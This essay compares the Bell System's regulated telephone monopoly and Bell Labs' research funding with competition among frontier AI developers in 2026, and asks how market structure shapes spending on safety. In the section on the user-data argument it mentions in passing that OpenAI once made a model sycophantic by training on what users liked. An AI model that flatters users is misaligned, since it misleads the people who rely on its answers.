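# The regulated telephone monopoly and safety incentives at frontier AI developers

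## How the Bell System became a regulated monopoly

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. There are only a few of them, and people who worry about what such models may do disagree on whether that is good. A few developers, protected from competition, might invest more or less in safety than many rivals would. Safety investment means the money, staff and computing power that a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to reduce the harm an AI system may do. A company with no close competitor has time to wait and test, but it can also do very little about safety without losing customers, since they have nowhere else to go.

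For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and the companies under it, the Bell System, ran nearly all telephone service in the United States as a monopoly, while public commissions controlled its prices. This left a long record of how one protected firm behaved. But the firm was in a different industry, and AI developers are currently neither monopolists nor utilities, so the record can probably do little more than make some arguments about AI more or less plausible. *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (Brookings, 2026) compared the telephone with AI and cautioned against expecting a new technology to repeat the history of an old one. It then described AI as following the telephone and the internet from early openness into consolidation, which suggests that the caution is hard to follow.

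### Competition, and Vail's case against it

Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept competitors out of the telephone business until 1893, when they began to expire. The best-known figures for what followed come from *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum* (2013), a speech by a critic of the monopoly who was then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates interstate telephone service. Pai counted eighty new competitors by 1894 and more than 3,000 less than ten years later. AT&T's market share fell from 95% in 1894 to 49% in 1907, and its reported return on investment fell from 46% in the patent years to 8%. Yamaguchi's *ヴェイル時代のベル・システム*, a Japanese history of the company in this period, puts the share at 55.5% in 1902 and 49.2% in 1907. From 1894 to 1907, the number of telephones in the country rose from 270,000 to about six million.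 Prices dropped, and many small towns got their first service.

Pai was arguing against regulation and chose facts that supported that argument, but growth on that scale is hard to dismiss. Rival exchanges in the same town often did not connect with each other, though, so a shopkeeper who wanted to reach everybody had to pay two companies. Some of those six million telephones were therefore second telephones for the same customer, which makes the growth less impressive.

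Theodore Vail, who had run AT&T twenty years earlier, returned as its president in 1907 and began buying its competitors. By September 1913, the federal government was suing over some of the purchases, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had overseen interstate telephone service since 1910, had an investigation pending. Vail responded with a signed public statement, published in Oregon's Morning Enterprise as *Mutual Relations and Interests of the Bell System and Public* (1913). The statement defends his own company in the middle of a lawsuit, but it is also an unusually clear argument for a protected monopoly.

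Vail argued that telephone service gains value with each person who joins, because subscribers pay to reach other people, and that it is worth most when it reaches everyone. Reaching everyone means serving some places that do not cover their own costs, with revenue from other places making up part of the shortfall. A competitor without this duty can serve only the profitable places. Building two complete networks would avoid that problem, but the public would pay two bills for two sets of wires. Vail concluded that there should be one system under common control and that regulation "cannot go hand in hand with competition".

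The case for a single telephone system combines two separate claims. The first is that the telephone is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can provide the wires and switches for the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. The second is that telephone service is more valuable when it reaches everyone, but this does not require a single owner if competing companies connect each other's calls. Vail anticipated this objection and replied that a call needs one continuous line from end to end, which only common control could provide efficiently. His reply looks weak now, because calls continued to cross from one company to another after the 1984 break-up, which separated the local telephone companies from AT&T and required them to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks.

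The part of the statement about prices matters more for the question about AI. Vail wanted rates high enough to pay for good wages, plant of the highest standard, scientific research, and reserves that would let the company replace old equipment as soon as something better came along. After investors got a fair return, anything left over would have to go into the plant or into cheaper or better service. This is the full protected-firm argument, that a company can look further ahead when no rival threatens it and its customers cover the cost.

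In exchange, Vail accepted permanent public commissions, which he said the company had been the first to advocate. They would work rather like courts, investigating each case before ruling. They would insist on efficiency and economy but otherwise stay out of management. Vail was therefore offering public control over prices, while the company would keep control over its operations.

In the statement, Vail also offered growth figures as proof that the policy worked. Between 1907 and the middle of 1913, Bell telephones rose from 2.73 million to 5.2 million, and telephones of independent companies connected to Bell's lines rose from 343,000 to 2.62 million. But competitors were still in business in those years, so the growth is little evidence of what a monopoly would have done.

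### The Kingsbury Commitment and the 1934 Act

On 19 December 1913, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury settled the government's case with a short letter to Attorney General James McReynolds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, he promised that AT&T would sell its stake of roughly 30% in Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, stop buying competing telephone companies whenever the Interstate Commerce Commission objected, and let independent exchanges connect to its long-distance lines.

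President Woodrow Wilson, in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), called it very gratifying that the company should volunteer to adjust its business to "the conditions of competition". The independents were also pleased, with some reason, since the company that had been buying them up had agreed to limit its purchases.

The result was close to the opposite of what Wilson expected. About 1,800 communities still had competing local exchanges, and in many of them AT&T and the independents traded territory so that each had no local competitor in its own area. The Commitment preserved "just local competitors", in Pai's phrase, without preserving competition between them. It also promised independents long-distance connections, but an independent that connected to AT&T had to use AT&T's lines wherever it could, which left little reason to build a rival long-distance network. Connection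 wasn't much of a change either, since by Vail's own count about 2,000 independent companies already had it three months before the letter.

Pai reads all this as a trap AT&T laid for a government that understood the business less well. That may give AT&T too much credit. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* traces much of the damage to later interpretations of the letter. In 1914 the Attorney General interpreted it to allow competing local exchanges to combine, even if Bell owned one of them. In 1917 another reinterpretation let AT&T buy competitors as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. On this account, the original terms had some force, but officials who had come to see local monopoly as natural weakened them. On either account, the promise depended on how the Justice Department interpreted it at the time, and it did not hold for long.

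Congress followed the officials in 1921 by exempting approved telephone mergers from antitrust law. State commissions, which had been spreading since about 1907, took charge of local rates. The Communications Act of 1934 completed the arrangement by creating the FCC to regulate interstate service. According to Pai, Congress sanctioned the monopoly in exchange for full-scale control of rates, which seems a fair description of the bargain.

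The Act left supervision divided between the FCC and state commissions, so no single regulator oversaw the whole Bell System. In its statistics for 1940, the FCC described its jurisdiction as covering carriers in interstate and international service but not those that operated mainly within one state. State commissions therefore regulated the Bell companies' local rates, while the FCC regulated long-distance rates between states.

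### The four parts of the Bell System

Under this arrangement, the Bell System had become the largest private employer in the country by 1974. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts its workforce at one million people, about 1.1% of all US workers, and its revenue at 1.7% of US gross domestic product. In 2020, Apple's revenue equaled 1.3% of US GDP and that of Alphabet, Google's parent, equaled 0.9%, even though both companies sell worldwide and the Bell System operated only in the US.

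AT&T sat at the top as the holding company, with four kinds of business beneath it:

- The local operating companies ran the exchanges and the wires to homes and offices, with more than 85% of local service. In the antitrust suit that led to the break-up, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* of 1974 listed twenty-three of them, and AT&T held every voting share in seventeen. About 1,705 independent companies served the rest of the country.
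- AT&T Long Lines carried calls between them and had 85% of long-distance service. More than 90% of interstate calls used Bell facilities for at least part of the way.
- Western Electric made the equipment and had 82% of that market. Its sales in 1973 came to $7.0 billion, of which $6.2 billion went to the Bell System itself.
- Bell Laboratories, founded in 1925, did the research and development. AT&T and Western Electric owned it jointly, and its 1974 budget for telecommunications work exceeded $500 million.

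Contracts tied the parts of the Bell System together. AT&T agreed to do continuous research and to share the results, patents and advice with the operating companies. Western Electric agreed to make or buy whatever equipment those companies ordered. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the suit, it put AT&T's total assets at more than $67 billion. The size of those assets matters because of how the commissions set prices.

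### What price control rewarded

The commissions used rate-of-return regulation, a form of price control that lets a firm recover its approved costs plus a set percentage on its invested capital. The capital that counts for this purpose is the rate base. The rule fits on one line:

**Revenue allowed = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (permitted return × rate base)**

The last term is the permitted profit, which the company uses to pay interest to its lenders and dividends to its shareholders. Depreciation is the yearly charge for equipment wearing out, and it lets the company gradually recover what it spent on that equipment.

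A hypothetical telephone company has a rate base of $1,000 million, a permitted return of 7%, and $400 million of other costs. Its permitted profit is $70 million, so its allowed revenue is $470 million. If it wants to spend another $10 million to improve the network, the result depends on the kind of spending.

| $ million a year | Before | $10 million more in expenses | $10 million more in capital |
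|---|---|---|---|
| Rate base | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| All other costs | 400 | 410 | 400 |
| Permitted profit at 7% | 70 | 70 | 70.7 |
| Allowed revenue | 470 | 480 | 470.7 |

If the company spends the $10 million on expenses, such as more maintenance staff, prices rise to cover the cost and profit stays the same. If it spends the money on capital, such as a backup switch, its permitted profit rises by $0.7 million a year.

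Customers also pay for the new switch's depreciation, which the table leaves out. If the switch loses value evenly over twenty years, they pay $0.5 million a year in depreciation, while the 7% applies to a smaller remaining value each year. Over the twenty years, they pay back the $10 million plus about $7.35 million in permitted profit.

Whether the company gains depends on what it pays to raise money. Vail reported that interest and dividends in 1912 came to 6.1% of the company's outstanding obligations. If investors would put up the $10 million at that rate, a 7% return would leave a surplus of about $90,000 in the first year. If they wanted 8%, the company's owners would lose money on the new switch. So the rule favours capital spending only when the commission sets the return above what investors require. In that case, it favours nearly any capital spending the commission will approve,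 whether or not the spending is useful.

Commissions reset prices only periodically, so between resets any extra expense reduces the company's profit and any saving increases it. Commissions can also refuse to approve a cost.

Even with those qualifications, a regulated monopoly is in a very different position from a company in open competition, such as an AI developer. No commission raises an AI developer's prices to cover its testing costs. If the developer spends $10 million on safety staff and its customers won't pay more, its profit falls by $10 million. Rate-of-return regulation removes most of that loss, but it adds a reward only for spending on equipment. Much AI safety investment would earn no such reward, because salaries count as an expense and the formula doesn't include delay, which may cost the most.

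### Reliability is not safety

The Bell System was known for reliability, meaning that its service kept working. Safety means that a service does no harm to its users or anyone else. A dead line is both a reliability failure and a safety failure when somebody needs an ambulance, but people can also be harmed while the service is working. A lineman can fall from a pole on a day when every call goes through, and the FCC's statistics for 1950 included a separate table of people killed or injured in accidents connected with the larger telephone companies' work. Similarly, an AI model that never goes offline is reliable, but its reliability makes things worse if a user is planning a cyberattack.

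The incentives also differ. A telephone customer notices a dead line at once and can complain to a commission, which can count the complaints. Harm from an AI system may fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and it may be discovered late or never. A protected company could spend heavily on the faults its customers notice and neglect the rest. Bell's reliability is therefore fairly good evidence about whether such a company will pay in advance to prevent failures that may never happen, but much weaker evidence about whether it will pay to protect people who aren't its customers.

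## How concentrated frontier AI development is

How far the Bell record applies to AI developers depends on how much competition they face, and there isn't much at the very top. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests of a model into one number. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. Three weeks later, another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, set a new record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) name the same three companies as the frontier developers, "and maybe xAI". Their law review essay argues that competition in AI is healthy, so they had no reason to understate the number of competitors.

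None of these companies has the steady profits that Bell had. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put the company's operating loss for that quarter at $13.5 billion. By the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped.

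Investors cover the difference. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November by selling shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI raised $110 billion in February from investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Some of these investors are also suppliers to AI developers: Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells AI chips. Google can instead draw on its older business, which has more than $400 billion in annual revenue.

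### How far behind the followers are

Many more developers work below the frontier, and many of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between each major open-weight release and the first day a publicly available closed model, one that customers can use only through a company's service, had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

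The 93 days include the time since Kimi came out, because a follower falls one day further behind each day until it releases something better. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found it on sale through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, so the delay was about 52 days for customers who didn't need the weights. On a different index that Willison cited, Kimi scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53.

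These figures probably understate somewhat how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may measure the gap better. The comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the gap may have changed.

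The gap also seems to be wider in cybersecurity, where a capable model can do the most obvious damage. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so it's hard to tell whether the gap is still closing. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

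A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a leading developer holds back a model because of what it can do, the delay may last only until an open-weight model catches up.

Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to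 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Investors may be subsidizing customers, which would exaggerate the fall in prices. OpenAI's costs for the quarter were about $23.5 billion, the sum of its revenue and operating loss. Even if the whole loss were a subsidy to customers, OpenAI could cover it by charging 2.35 times as much, if no customers left. That increase is small compared with a 13-fold fall in price every year. As Roodman and Bye point out, a benchmark score is only a rough proxy for what customers buy, but the direction of prices doesn't seem to be in doubt.

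### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

A market can be competitive now and still be heading for monopoly, as the telephone business was in 1907. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) argues that parts of the AI industry are already monopolies or oligopolies, and that the technology tends to keep them that way. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application that calls a model, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. New applications appear all the time, but they depend on a few companies in the lower layers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the cloud layer.

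Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so a developer's average cost per answer falls as it serves more people. The developer with the most users may also collect the most data from them, use it to improve the model, and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib treat this argument as representative of a wider group of economic analyses, including one by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra.

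Economists define natural monopoly by subadditive cost. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then one firm is cheaper than two when

**C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)**

for any way of dividing the output between them. Suppose that training a model costs a fixed amount F and that each answer costs c. One firm serving everyone pays F + c(Q₁ + Q₂). Two firms, each training its own model, pay 2F + c(Q₁ + Q₂). The difference is F, which is always more than zero, so AI passes the test.

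Almost any software does too, but software markets often have several competitors. The size of F relative to everything else is what matters in practice. Goldstein and Salib use a training cost of $1 billion, a cost of $5 billion for answering users, and revenue of more than $10 billion. With these numbers, a second firm adds only 17% to the total cost, and even the $9 billion total for four firms is less than the revenue.

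A single training run may be the wrong cost to count, though, because a developer has to keep paying for research and new models to stay at the frontier. OpenAI's accounts suggest that this costs much more than $1 billion. If its $10 billion of revenue just covered the cost of serving customers, the other $13.5 billion of its costs would be fixed.

| $ billion | Fixed cost | Cost of serving users | One firm | Two firms | Extra cost |
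|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Salib's example | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| OpenAI, one quarter, rough guess | 13.5 | 10 | 23.5 | 37 | 57% |

The second row is very rough. OpenAI may not have spent exactly its revenue on serving users, and some of its other spending was presumably on marketing. It also spends this much partly because it has rivals, and a monopolist might choose a much smaller research budget. Still, the fixed costs of frontier AI look much larger than Goldstein and Salib's example implies.

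The formula also assumes that the two firms sell the same product. Goldstein and Salib point out that some customers prefer Claude for writing code, others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, and some will pay for both. For those customers, the F spent on a second model isn't simply wasted.

### How well the reply holds up

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that a lead in AI doesn't last long enough to become a monopoly. They give two reasons. First, a model's performance rises slowly with the computing power used to train it, so a follower that settles for slightly lower performance can save most of the money. Second, training methods improve. They cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training to a given level halves about every eight months, so a model that first cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. They compare this with a railway whose rivals could lay the same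 track for half as much every eight months, which probably could not have stayed a monopoly.

The evidence on lags supports this fairly well. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and Raschka's figures for earlier releases, going back to 2024, mostly fall between two and six months. Goldstein and Salib put the lag at six months in their essay.

The evidence that following the frontier is cheap is weaker. Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek's V3, which cost just over $5 million to train in 2024, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Critics answered that the $5 million left out the research that made such a cheap model possible. Goldstein and Salib accept this but reply that others can now repeat the result for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. That is true of V3, but it doesn't establish what it costs to be two months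 behind the frontier in late 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. That is real competition, but Moonshot still charged for its best model as a service.

The leaders also benefit from falling costs. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier companies keep making each level of performance cheaper to run too. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", since the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. On this view, a company can lose its advantage in every old task and still earn a premium on the newest ones. This could keep the same three or four companies in front for a long time, though it doesn't create a monopoly.

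Goldstein and Salib's answer on user data now looks like the weakest part of their argument. Developers used to improve models mainly by training them on more human writing. Goldstein and Salib argue that progress now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In their view, developers need engineers who can build good environments, and user data is "to a first approximation, irrelevant". They also note that OpenAI once made a model sycophantic by training it too heavily on what users liked.

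But reinforcement learning can also use feedback from customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies one area where closed developers could pull clearly ahead, potentially by training directly on their users' feedback. A company that only publishes weights can't easily do this, because other people run its model and it doesn't see how the model is used. This is a prediction, and the short lags of late 2026 don't yet show such an advantage. If the advantage did appear, it would come from the same loop of users and data that worries Narechania and Sitaraman's side of the debate.

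Goldstein and Salib's last argument is that a little market power is useful. They rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for work on innovation. As Goldstein and Salib describe that work, innovation is fastest when firms face enough competition to push them to innovate but not so much that they can't profit from a new idea. A frontier developer would earn high profits for a few months until followers competed them away, and would then have to innovate again. This is partly why Goldstein and Salib oppose regulating AI companies' prices and quality.

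Roodman and Bye found that prices fall most steeply right after a new level is reached, which fits this account. There is less evidence of the profits. OpenAI is losing money and depends on investors who hope for profits later. That hope is hard to reconcile with the rest of Goldstein and Salib's essay, in which they sketch a future where each of the four leading companies earns about $100 billion a year in 2045, at a margin of 1%. Anthropic's new shareholders have already valued it at fifteen times that sum, nineteen years before that date. They could be wrong, but they presumably expect much better margins, which would require either more lasting market power or an even larger market.

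Even if the argument is right, it is about innovation in general. The theory gives no reason to expect a developer to spend temporary profits on safety rather than on reaching the next level sooner.

### Models that the public can't use

All of these lags are measured from a closed model's public release. As Raschka notes, the developer may have had the model for some time before that. Developers also sometimes give their strongest models only to selected users. Claude Mythos Preview, one of two models in which AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, was initially limited to selected users in April 2026. If a developer keeps a model private for three months and a follower matches it three months after release, the real lag is six months.

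Restricting access to a model weakens the fast-follower argument for some purposes. A model that few people can buy earns little from the general public, so it gives its developer little power over prices. Restriction matters more if the developer uses the model to speed up its own research, because its lead could then grow while outsiders see a steady gap of three or four months. Restriction may also slow the followers, to the extent that they learn from the leaders' published outputs. The public figures are therefore decent evidence about competition for customers but rather poor evidence about who has the most capable AI.

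Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, though they agree that both are more concentrated than models. Open-weight models don't solve this problem, because anyone who downloads one still needs computers to run it. The chip market is shifting somewhat. Google designs its own AI chips, and Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom's shipments of them doubled in computing power in a single quarter. But Google is also one of the three big cloud companies and a frontier developer, so its success with chips would replace one kind of concentration with another.

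### Four differences from the telephone

A Bell operating company was usually the only telephone provider in its territory, so a household that disliked the service could not choose another. AI developers have no such territories, and a customer anywhere with internet access can generally choose among several of them. Willison tried Kimi on the day it came out, using a tool that can send prompts to any service that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Changing supplier doesn't require new wires, though it can take more work for a company that has built its products around one model.

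An independent telephone exchange could offer its customers less if it could not connect to Bell's long-distance lines. A small AI developer can offer a complete service without anyone's permission, because a Claude user gets nothing extra when a friend also uses Claude. The nearest equivalent to Bell's lines is probably cloud computing, which a small developer may have to rent from a company that also sells competing models.

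Rate-of-return regulation also made Bell's revenue far safer than Anthropic's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has promised to pay cloud providers many billions of dollars, while its own customers can leave at any time. Anthropic must keep paying even if demand slows. A company in that position has less room than Bell had to spend on something its customers don't ask for.

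No foreign company competed with Bell for local calls in Ohio, but Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models, and American customers can download them. This competition could weaken, because computing power is much less evenly spread across countries than models are. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. For now, to give an American developer the kind of protection Bell had, Congress would have to exempt it from antitrust law and also block foreign models, including ones that people have already downloaded.

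The market for the very strongest models is an oligopoly rather than a monopoly. Three or four companies compete hard, and most of the others are a few months behind. Cloud computing is also an oligopoly, with less competition from smaller providers. Neither word seems right for the much larger market in models good enough for everyday work, which has many suppliers and collapsing prices. The natural monopoly argument can't be ruled out, mainly because research costs are so high and developers may make more use of customer feedback. But unlike the Bell System for most of its history, an AI developer in late 2026 can lose its customers within months.

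## Bell Laboratories and who paid for long-horizon research

Bell's customers could not switch to another telephone company, and a small part of their monthly bills funded research that might take decades to produce useful results. Most of that money came through the licence contract, under which each local operating company paid AT&T a fee and AT&T spent part of it on research at Bell Laboratories. Western Electric paid the Laboratories separately to design particular products, and recovered the cost when it sold the equipment to the operating companies.

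### The licence fee

The fee originally covered more than research. In a 1930 case about telephone rates in Chicago, the US Supreme Court said Illinois Bell paid AT&T a percentage of its revenue, partly to rent telephones and partly for engineering, financial and other services. At the end of 1927, AT&T sold the telephones to the operating companies and cut the fee from 4% to 2%. According to History of Computer Communications, the companies paid $38.2 million, which was $14.4 million more than the telephones' depreciated value in AT&T's books. The lower fee doesn't mean that research had become cheaper, because the operating companies now owned the telephones instead of renting them. They could presumably also earn a return on them.

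By 1950 the fee was 1% of revenue, and California's commission thought even that was too high. According to the Supreme Court of California, the commission estimated what the services cost and allowed Pacific Telephone, the Bell company in California, about $250,000 a year less than the contract required. The court held that the commission could not stop Pacific from paying AT&T. It could only exclude part of the payment when it set prices, which left that cost to Pacific's shareholders. AT&T held about 90% of the shares.

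The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) gives the most detailed account of where the money went. Two accountants on the commission's staff spent about two years on the subject. The commission believed this was the first complete investigation of the licence contract, which had existed in similar form since 1918.

Pacific's payments rose every year, through two recessions, from $12.2 million in 1965 to $69.4 million in 1977. This is good evidence that the funding was secure, but it paid for more than research. In October 1974, AT&T stopped charging 1% of revenue and began billing its actual costs, plus a return on the capital it used to provide the services. Pacific's payment rose by $17.0 million the next year, while its share of Bell Laboratories' research costs rose by only $2.3 million. Most of the increase went to AT&T's other departments, whose work included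 marketing and public relations. If a regulator let AI developers pass their safety costs on to customers, it would probably have the same trouble excluding other costs.

The two kinds of payment also entered telephone prices differently. The licence fee counted as an operating expense, so subscribers covered it but Pacific made no profit on it. Western Electric's development costs were included in the price of its equipment, which went into the rate base and earned a return. The rate-of-return formula therefore gave the operating companies more reason to want new equipment than scientific research.

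The commission's staff argued that $153.9 million of the $218.0 million that Bell Laboratories billed for research in a year was the early part of product development, and that Western Electric should pay for it rather than telephone subscribers. Competing manufacturers had to recover their research costs from their own products, while subscribers paid for much of Western Electric's research. Pacific's witnesses replied that the research served the whole network. Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, said much of it would probably not be done if the operating companies stopped paying, because it went far beyond what manufacturers normally fund.

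The commission decided that basic and applied research were equally useful to the network and to Western Electric's competitive products, so it had subscribers pay half the cost. Its decision as a whole cut Pacific's allowed revenue by $5.8 million a year and required a refund, but AT&T could still bill Pacific the full amount.

The quality assurance group at Bell Laboratories survived without any cut. It set standards for equipment, tested it on behalf of the operating companies, and could stop Western Electric from shipping a product that failed. Kenneth McKay, an executive vice president of the Laboratories, compared the group to a customer protection agency. It may be the closest thing in the Bell System to a safety team that can block the release of an AI model. Its money came from the operating companies, which would have to use any faulty equipment, rather than from the manufacturer.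 But the group was not independent, because AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned the Laboratories.

### How much went to basic research

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that Bell Laboratories had 6,000 employees in 1950, one third of them scientists and engineers. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) puts the total at about 11,000 a decade or so later. Only 15% of the scientists and engineers by then, about 500 people, worked in the research department. The rest developed devices and systems for the telephone network or the military.

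By the mid-1970s there were almost 16,000 employees, more than 2,000 of them with doctorates. The Laboratories employed 2.5% of all the physicists in the United States who held PhD. Physics Today's *Bell Labs executives express concern over antitrust suit* gave the budget for 1975 as $656.5 million, not much less than the $710 million that the National Science Foundation had for the whole country. The money came from these sources:

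| Source, 1975 | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Western Electric, for designing specific products | 320.2 | 48.8% |
| AT&T, for research and early development | 223.5 | 34.1% |
| Operating companies, paid directly | 62.5 | 9.5% |
| Government | 49.5 | 7.5% |
| Other | 0.8 | 0.1% |

Even the AT&T money went mostly to practical work, such as planning the network and testing whether a new technology was feasible. McKay told the California commission that about a quarter of it went to basic research, which aimed only at scientific understanding. That is roughly $55 million of the $218.0 million, or 8% of the Laboratories' budget.

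Basic research cost subscribers very little. In 1977 the licence fee was 2.08% of Pacific's operating expenses. About 40% of the fee went to Bell Laboratories, and about a quarter of that to basic research. Basic research therefore took about 0.2% of Pacific's operating expenses, or around 20 cents in every $100. The percentages come from slightly different years and McKay called his own figure approximate, but no plausible correction would make basic research a large expense.

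Bruce Hannay, the vice president in charge of research, said the operating companies paid for basic research because nobody could say how much of a physics experiment belonged in the price of a particular switch, and trying to work it out could become "an endless problem". Hannay also said that the Laboratories took a broad view of what might be relevant to communications. They paid for some astrophysics, but not for experiments in high-energy physics.

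### From vacuum tubes to the transistor

The transistor is the best argument for this way of funding research. In the 1930s, the telephone network used vacuum tubes to amplify calls that faded over long distances. Tubes were bulky and used a lot of power, and ordinary ones worked poorly at the high frequencies that communications engineers were beginning to use. Engineers therefore went back to crystals of semiconductors such as silicon, which conduct electricity less well than metals and often let it through more easily in one direction.

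Bell Laboratories had already hired several physicists who studied solids, including William Shockley and Walter Brattain. They and others hoped to make a semiconductor amplify a signal. Nelson describes the reasoning as a simple analogy. A vacuum tube also passed current in one direction, and engineers had made it an amplifier by adding a wire grid to control the flow. A grid in a crystal should therefore do the same, but the crystal's active layer was so thin that a grid was hard to fit.

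The Second World War interrupted this work, but wartime radar research solved one of its problems. Radar needed better crystal detectors, so researchers at Bell and Purdue University learned to make very pure germanium and silicon and to add exact amounts of other elements. The added elements determine how a semiconductor carries current. Negatively charged electrons carry most of the current in n-type material, while "holes" carry most of it in p-type material. A hole is a place where an electron is missing, and it behaves like a positive charge.

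In the summer of 1945, Shockley persuaded the research director, Mervin Kelly, to bring the solid-state scientists together in one group. The group had about half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty to thirty scientists, probably fewer than half of whom worked on semiconductors. Shockley wanted an amplifier, but the project's early reports gave its purpose as learning more about semiconductors. They listed a few devices that might result but didn't mention an amplifier.

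Shockley's new idea was to control the current with an electric field from outside the crystal. He calculated that this would amplify a signal, but in experiments in 1946 and 1947 the effect was about a thousandth of what he predicted, and sometimes it went the wrong way. John Bardeen, who had joined the group from outside, suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were weakening the effect of the field. He and Brattain then ran experiments to test this theory and find a way around the problem.

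On 16 December 1947, Bardeen and Brattain attached three metal contacts to a sliver of germanium and amplified a signal nearly a hundredfold, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor* (1997). They showed it to Bell executives a week later. Nelson stresses that they had not expected this result. The device worked because holes, the less common charges in n-type germanium, were flowing through it, and scientists had paid attention only to the electrons. Once Shockley saw that the holes mattered, he worked out a better design on paper. The Laboratories had a reliable version in 1951.

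Making a transistor that the telephone network could use took much more work. Early transistors were handmade, and a slammed door could change how one worked. Bell Laboratories spent more on improving transistors than it had on the original project.

### What the transistor owed to the monopoly

Secure funding clearly helped. Shockley's first design failed for two years, and the group could spend that time finding out why. But companies without a monopoly could also afford half a million dollars a year. Nelson argues that basic research is profitable for a company with a wide range of products because it's likely to have a use for whatever the research finds. The monopoly gave Bell that range, but other large companies had it too. The chemical company DuPont had no commission setting its prices to cover the cost of research, yet in the 1960s it published more papers in the American Chemical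 Society's journals than MIT and Caltech combined, according to the business news site Quartz.

The network also gave scientists a long list of problems worth solving. A history of the Laboratories' solid-state physics in Physics Today traces the whole programme to the technical needs of a growing telephone industry. Scientists had a lot of freedom, but managers steered them by deciding whom to hire, and the managers hired no geneticists and few organic chemists. They also asked some eminent scientists to change direction, including Karl Jansky, who discovered radio waves from the Milky Way while working at Bell. Bell had limited patience for long-horizon research with no obvious connection to telephones.

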